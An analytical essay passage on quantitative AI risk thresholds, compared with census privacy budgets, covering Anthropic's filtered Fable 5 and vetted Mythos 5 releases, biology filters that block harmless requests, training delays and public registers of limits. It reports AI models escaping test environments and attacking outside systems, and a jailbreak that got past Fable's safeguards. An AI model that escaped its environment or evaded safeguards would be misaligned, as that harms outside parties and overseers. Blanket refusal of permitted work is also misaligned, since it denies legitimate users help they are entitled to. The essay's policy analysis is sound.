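When researchers recalculated the Census Bureau's epsilon more exactly, it went down, because the published figure was a proven upper limit. An estimate of AI risk can be too high or too low, and a more complete calculation may raise it, as it does when AI also helps with existing attempts. The range given with an estimate does not cover kinds of attack the analysts left out, and Murray and colleagues say their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past.

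Both kinds of number depend on a fixed measurement procedure. A legal limit on epsilon would need accounting rules, and a limit based on the test network would have to specify how much computing the AI model may use, what software it runs in and how many attempts it gets. More computing improves results on this network by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found 3 completions, and the later one found 6.

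Anterola and colleagues propose that a single complete takeover should trigger extra safeguards, whatever the dollar estimate. Whether a model triggers them then depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only a 12 percent chance of failing twenty. A company that ran fewer attempts would be less likely to trigger the safeguards. Fixing the number of attempts prevents this, but a fixed AI test loses its value as models improve, unlike a rule for calculating epsilon.

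### Twenty models at $1 billion each

The limit of $1 billion a year applies to each AI model separately. If a regulator allowed twenty models to add that much harm each, the total could reach $20 billion a year without any company breaking the rule. Keeping the total at $1 billion would limit each model to $50 million. A model like Mythos Preview would then need safeguards that cut its exposure to about 0.07 percent of public access.

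The true total could be lower than the sum if criminals merely switched from one model to another, or higher if they combined several, for example by using one for tasks that another refuses. Epsilons are easier to add because their sum is an upper limit on privacy loss, no matter how an attacker combines the tables.

Anterola and colleagues add up harm across kinds of attack but not across models. A shared limit would need an authority to track the total harm and divide the limit among companies, as the Census Bureau divided its privacy-loss budget among tables. The authority would also have to decide whether a company's old model keeps its share after a new one replaces it, and how much to reserve for companies that have not yet released a model.

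### Added risk compared with what?

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, much as the results of the attack on the 2010 census depended on what counted as a fair guess. SaferAI compares each AI model with a world without AI. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021.

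Many company frameworks instead compare a new model with existing AI. Jackson and colleagues argue that this can lead to a "gradual normalization of intolerable risks". Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each adds $0.9 billion of yearly harm compared with the models before it. Each model stays under a $1 billion limit, but together they add $4.5 billion. If harm were measured against a world without AI, the total would have exceeded the limit at the second release.

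Companies have a reasonable argument for the moving baseline. If criminals can already use an equally capable rival model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. This matters to a company deciding whether to release its own model, but a regulator responsible for total risk needs a fixed baseline.

Harm in a world without AI becomes harder to estimate over time, because fewer statistics describe such a world. Jackson and colleagues report that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. The $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues treat as harm without AI may therefore include some harm from AI.

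Epsilon avoids the problem because its definition fixes the baseline, so privacy loss from earlier tables never becomes the new normal.

### Are rough numbers better than hidden ones?

A company that calls a model's remaining risk acceptable has made some judgment of how large that risk is, even if it publishes no estimate. Murray and colleagues concede that their numbers are very uncertain, but argue that publishing them lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. A numeric prediction is also much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If analysts predict that AI will multiply cybercrime damage by ten and yearly losses barely change, they have to revise their risk model.

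The calculation by Anterola and colleagues supports this argument. They published every input, so anyone can work out that most of the harm comes from common crime, and that the result more than doubles when AI also helps existing attackers.

Officials may trust a number more than the people who produced it do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", partly because one risk may consist of many interacting scenarios. It points out that risk managers don't have to express a risk as a single value. A regulator could ask for a range, the assumptions that affect it most and a separate account of the worst cases.

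How much precision a regulator needs depends on the decision. If a model's estimated risk is many times over the limit under every plausible assumption, a rough estimate may be enough to show that the model needs strong safeguards before public release. The same estimate could not show that safeguards leaving 1 percent of the exposure are acceptable while those leaving 2 percent are not.

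## 2025 to 2026: who bears the cost of AI thresholds and how they are explained

Strict limits on an AI model restrict people who would have used it well, while loose limits endanger others, including some who may never have used it. Anthropic's 2026 releases show both problems. The company sold its strongest models with filters that blocked whole subjects and offered less restricted versions to vetted users. By the end of November, it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improved.

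### Who gets refused

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had some filters lifted and was for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure companies. When one of Fable's filters fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and fired in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

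The filters fired far more often in biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explained that August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to delay the launch for everyone by weeks or months while staff built a more precise filter. Anthropic expected biology users to be frustrated, but thought the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic." *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

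The August revision cut biology refusals by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Fable could now help people understand symptoms or lab results, but it still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. That left it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Safe and dangerous work are hard to separate in these fields. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

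Anthropic's tests suggest what these researchers were missing. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the company asked Mythos 5.1, the September version, to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Biologists without vetted access could not get this help because molecular design is one of the subjects that Fable hands over.

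In September, Anthropic eased some limits on security work by letting the public use Fable to find software flaws. The filters still redirected requests for penetration testing, in which a defender attacks a system with its owner's permission. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organizations, though Anthropic was working with the US government to add others. A hospital in Spain therefore had to use a weaker model to test its own network, although it faced the same criminals as a hospital in Ohio.

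Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the vetting programmes for security and biomedical work as recently expanded. Unlike large institutions, small ones may not be able to spare someone to apply for vetted access. The secure centres where approved researchers can use confidential census data have the same weakness.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model apart from their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the filters reduce performance. On a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable 55.8 percent. Some of the gap may be chance, but Anthropic says the filters probably lowered Fable's scores.

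### What an average refusal rate hides

Safety filters can fire in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and still shut out a small group entirely. If 3 percent of sessions concern biology and the filters fire in all of those and in 2 percent of the rest, the average is 4.9 percent. Biologists would then have no usable product, while most people would notice only an occasional interruption.

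The census produced the same pattern, since an error of five people is trivial for a city but serious for a village. In both cases, the people with the largest relative losses noticed quickly because they could compare what they received with what they needed. Some could also leave, and in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company founder Joseph Perla says users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

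The published rates don't show how often the filters are wrong. The 5 percent includes dangerous requests as well as harmless ones, and a fall of 85 percent means little without the starting rate. Anthropic also reported about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for people using its programming tool, but part of that drop came from the decision to allow searches for software flaws, some of which the filters had correctly blocked under the old rule. A lower refusal rate can therefore mean a more accurate filter, a looser limit or both.

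If misuse is rare, most of the people that even an accurate filter refuses are innocent. Suppose users ask a million biology questions in a week, and ten come from people who want to build a weapon. A filter that blocks every question would stop all ten. One that stops all ten while blocking 85 percent fewer questions would still refuse about 150,000, or 15,000 for each dangerous one.

Suppose the looser filter misses one of the ten. If each needless refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the looser filter saves users about $850,000 a week. It is the better choice only if the expected harm from the missed request is below that amount. Users can help estimate the savings, but the expected harm depends on the kind of biological risk that researchers have so far declined to quantify.

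### Small developers and open models

The main legal thresholds exclude most small developers. The EU's applies only above 10^25 training operations, and California requires safety frameworks only from large developers. The largest companies' own precautions, which a company with twenty engineers could not match, suggest why. OpenAI's monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.

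If a small developer builds a dangerous model, an exemption based on size shifts the burden to the public. A threshold based on capability or expected harm would cover that developer, but it could impose a large company's costs on a small one.

Projects that publish their models' weights for anyone to download can't vet users, keep a filter in place or withdraw the model later. The cybercrime calculation for Mythos Preview assumed that downloadable weights would create twice as much exposure as public access. To meet a $1 billion limit, exposure had to be cut to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level. For a model that capable, such a limit would effectively ban publishing the weights.

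Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company signed it, but Anthropic did not. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The 2024 expert survey by Schuett and colleagues included separate thresholds for open models as an option. A separate threshold would make the treatment of open models explicit, but a looser one would allow more danger from open models than from closed ones.

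### What a delay costs and what it buys

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes new AI laws and describes the company's own precautions. One precaution was the pause in general release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft.

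Neither measure took an existing model away from anyone. The losers are people who would have benefited from the next model, and most of them will never know it. Unlike a biologist blocked by a filter, who can complain, a patient whose treatment arrives six weeks late can't trace the delay to a training schedule. Investors did not obviously lose. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

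Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

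Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence (ASI). The waiting-period estimates below assume that companies comply as AI research speeds up.

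| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
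| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Both sets of estimates come from the same group's model, so they are not independent. They also measure only delay. The benefit of the extra six weeks could be far greater than three days of extra time if they prevent the theft of the next model, or close to nothing if Anthropic uses them badly. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of one year.

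### Victims who are not customers

During a test, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a customer in that test. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments in 2026, and that some attacked outside systems. A small firm that pays a ransomware gang may never have used the AI model that helped the criminals.

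A biological attack could harm people anywhere. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) describes at least five cases in which suspected bad actors got around Claude's regional access controls. A company's own lapses can add to the danger. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. These figures measure exposure and don't show that anyone was harmed.

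Customers can complain about a strict filter or leave, so a company quickly learns about the problems it causes. Future victims can't do either, but liability law gives them some protection once they have been harmed. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave that protection intact, so that companies pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives. A victim has to trace the harm to a particular model, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

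The comparison with the census starts to fail here. In the census, the people who lost accuracy partly overlapped with those who gained privacy, but a biologist usually has no connection to the stranger whom a filter may protect.

The benefit to people refused by an AI filter is also less certain. Census noise certainly makes some figures less accurate, but it also gives every respondent a provable limit on what the tables can reveal. A refused biologist definitely loses the AI's help, while the harm the refusal is meant to reduce might never have happened. If no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the filter prevented one.

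An AI company can also correct an excessive limit more easily than the Census Bureau can. Anthropic relaxed its biology filter after two months, while a town's census count stays in use for a decade. This is a good argument for starting with a strict limit and loosening it later, since a pandemic can't be reversed. But that approach works only if the company keeps looking for needless refusals after its largest customers stop complaining.

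### How much risk would people accept?

Weighing these costs requires knowing how much risk people would tolerate. The 2024 expert survey is little help, because none of its statements specified a level of risk. An expert could agree that there should be a threshold for unacceptable risk without saying whether it should be one in a hundred or one in a million.

The survey also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative and easy to communicate, but Schuett and colleagues did not list these among the main points of agreement. This suggests that explaining a limit to the public was not the experts' first concern, though it doesn't mean they rejected either criterion.

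*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also leaves communication and consultation out of its research agenda to keep the scope manageable, although most risk management standards include them.

A useful survey question would have to specify the harm, the period, what people would give up to avoid the harm, and whether the limit covers one model or all of them. Someone who accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for one model may not realize that twenty such models would bring the total to about 1 in 500. In the experiments on explaining epsilon, the explanation that people understood least persuaded the most people to share their data. So agreement with a risk limit would be weak evidence unless the survey also tested whether people understood the limit.

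### "Very small" and one in a million

Amodei's essay states its goal in words rather than numbers, saying that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small," though never zero. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Without a number, readers can't tell how much of the disagreement is about the danger itself and how much is about the meaning of "very small." People might use that phrase for either a 1 percent or a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, but the first works out to 80 million expected deaths and the second to 8,000.

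A risk described in words can also have an unclear baseline. Anthropic said Fable 5 could give an attacker "significant uplift," meaning capabilities "they could not find anywhere else." By that definition, the uplift would disappear as soon as a rival sold an equally capable model without filters, even though the public would be in more danger.

Limits stated in words are still hard to avoid. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block a model that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public," through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects disputed judgment calls whatever the process, because the science of risk assessment is too weak. Putting a number in the law would not settle these disputes either if two competent teams could produce estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

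Very small probabilities are hard to picture. In the epsilon experiments, a grid of 100 icons helped people understand the odds. To show a one-in-a-million risk in the same way, a regulator would need 10,000 grids with a single coloured icon among them. Most readers would probably see little difference between that risk and one of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

A precise figure can also reassure people too much. The US government restricted Fable days after its launch in June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government was responding to a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Fable returned on 1 July with a filter that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases," according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If each attempt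 had an independent 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Besides the 99 percent figure, the public needs to know how many attempts the company allows before it closes an account. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, also warned that the new filter might refuse more harmless requests.

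Limits stated in days are much easier to understand. The mathematician Olle Häggström had likened Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. When Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 and called the offer inadequate (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A specific number is useful to the public, though it may be unpleasant for a company, because critics can challenge it directly, as critics of the census did with epsilon.

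The wait still depends on wording, because it applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities." The 14-day figure also doesn't measure risk. The AI Futures Project had to estimate the delay that 14 days would cause, and someone would still have to work out how much that delay improves safety.

A clear limit therefore needs both words that define the harm and the baseline, and a number that sets how much of that harm is tolerable. The explanation should also give the range of the estimates, because a single figure hides how uncertain they are.

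### Three practices from the census

The Census Bureau released five demonstration files before it set epsilon. An AI company could similarly run several versions of a filter on past requests and publish how often each would refuse questions in different subjects. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts when it rewrote its biology rules, but only after the public had used the strictest version for weeks. A published trial would have let biologists object before the launch.

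Such a trial would show what users lose under each version but not how much harm each prevents. The census consultation had the same gap. Publishing examples of what a filter allows could also help attackers. Outside evaluators could instead publish the rates without the examples. Johnson reports that Anthropic already gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access," so those three might be able to do this.

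A second practice is to publish losses for each affected group, as researchers did for places and racial groups in the census. Anthropic's disclosures provide part of such a breakdown.

| Group | What Anthropic has disclosed | What a full table would add |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Filters fired in under 5% of sessions at launch | Share of those sessions that were harmless |
| Biologists | Almost all questions blocked at launch, about 85% fewer refusals since August | Refusals by field, and the wait for vetted access |
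| Security defenders | About 60% fewer interventions per session since September | Rate for defenders alone, and applicants turned away |
| Future users | Next model's training at least six weeks late | Benefits lost through the delay |
| Potential victims | Some attempts at misuse that it blocked | Expected harm with and without the limit |

The table would make it harder to hide a small group's losses in an average. But its last row would depend on a risk model, so the figure used to justify all the others would be the least reliable. People would still have to decide how much inconvenience to thousands of biologists is worth a small reduction in a stranger's risk of death. The table's smallest categories might also need disclosure protection, because a row for toxicologists in one small country could describe a single customer.

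The third practice is a public register of limits and changes, like the registry of epsilons that Dwork and her co-authors proposed for differential privacy. Anthropic keeps a partial register for its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One entry concerns an internal method for finding ways past the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme. The register records the goal's February wording, its target date of 1 January 2027, and the date in October when the company completed it.

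A shared register would let readers compare companies and see which commitments each has dropped. Anthropic once promised to halt development if its safeguards were not ready for a dangerous new capability, but later dropped the promise, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company then voluntarily delayed training in November. A register would show that Anthropic's current policy had not required the delay and that the company could reverse it.

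A register would not show whether a limit is strict enough or whether a company keeps to it. During the 11 months when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors, a register based on the company's own reports could have listed them as working. Someone outside the company would have to check the entries against its systems.
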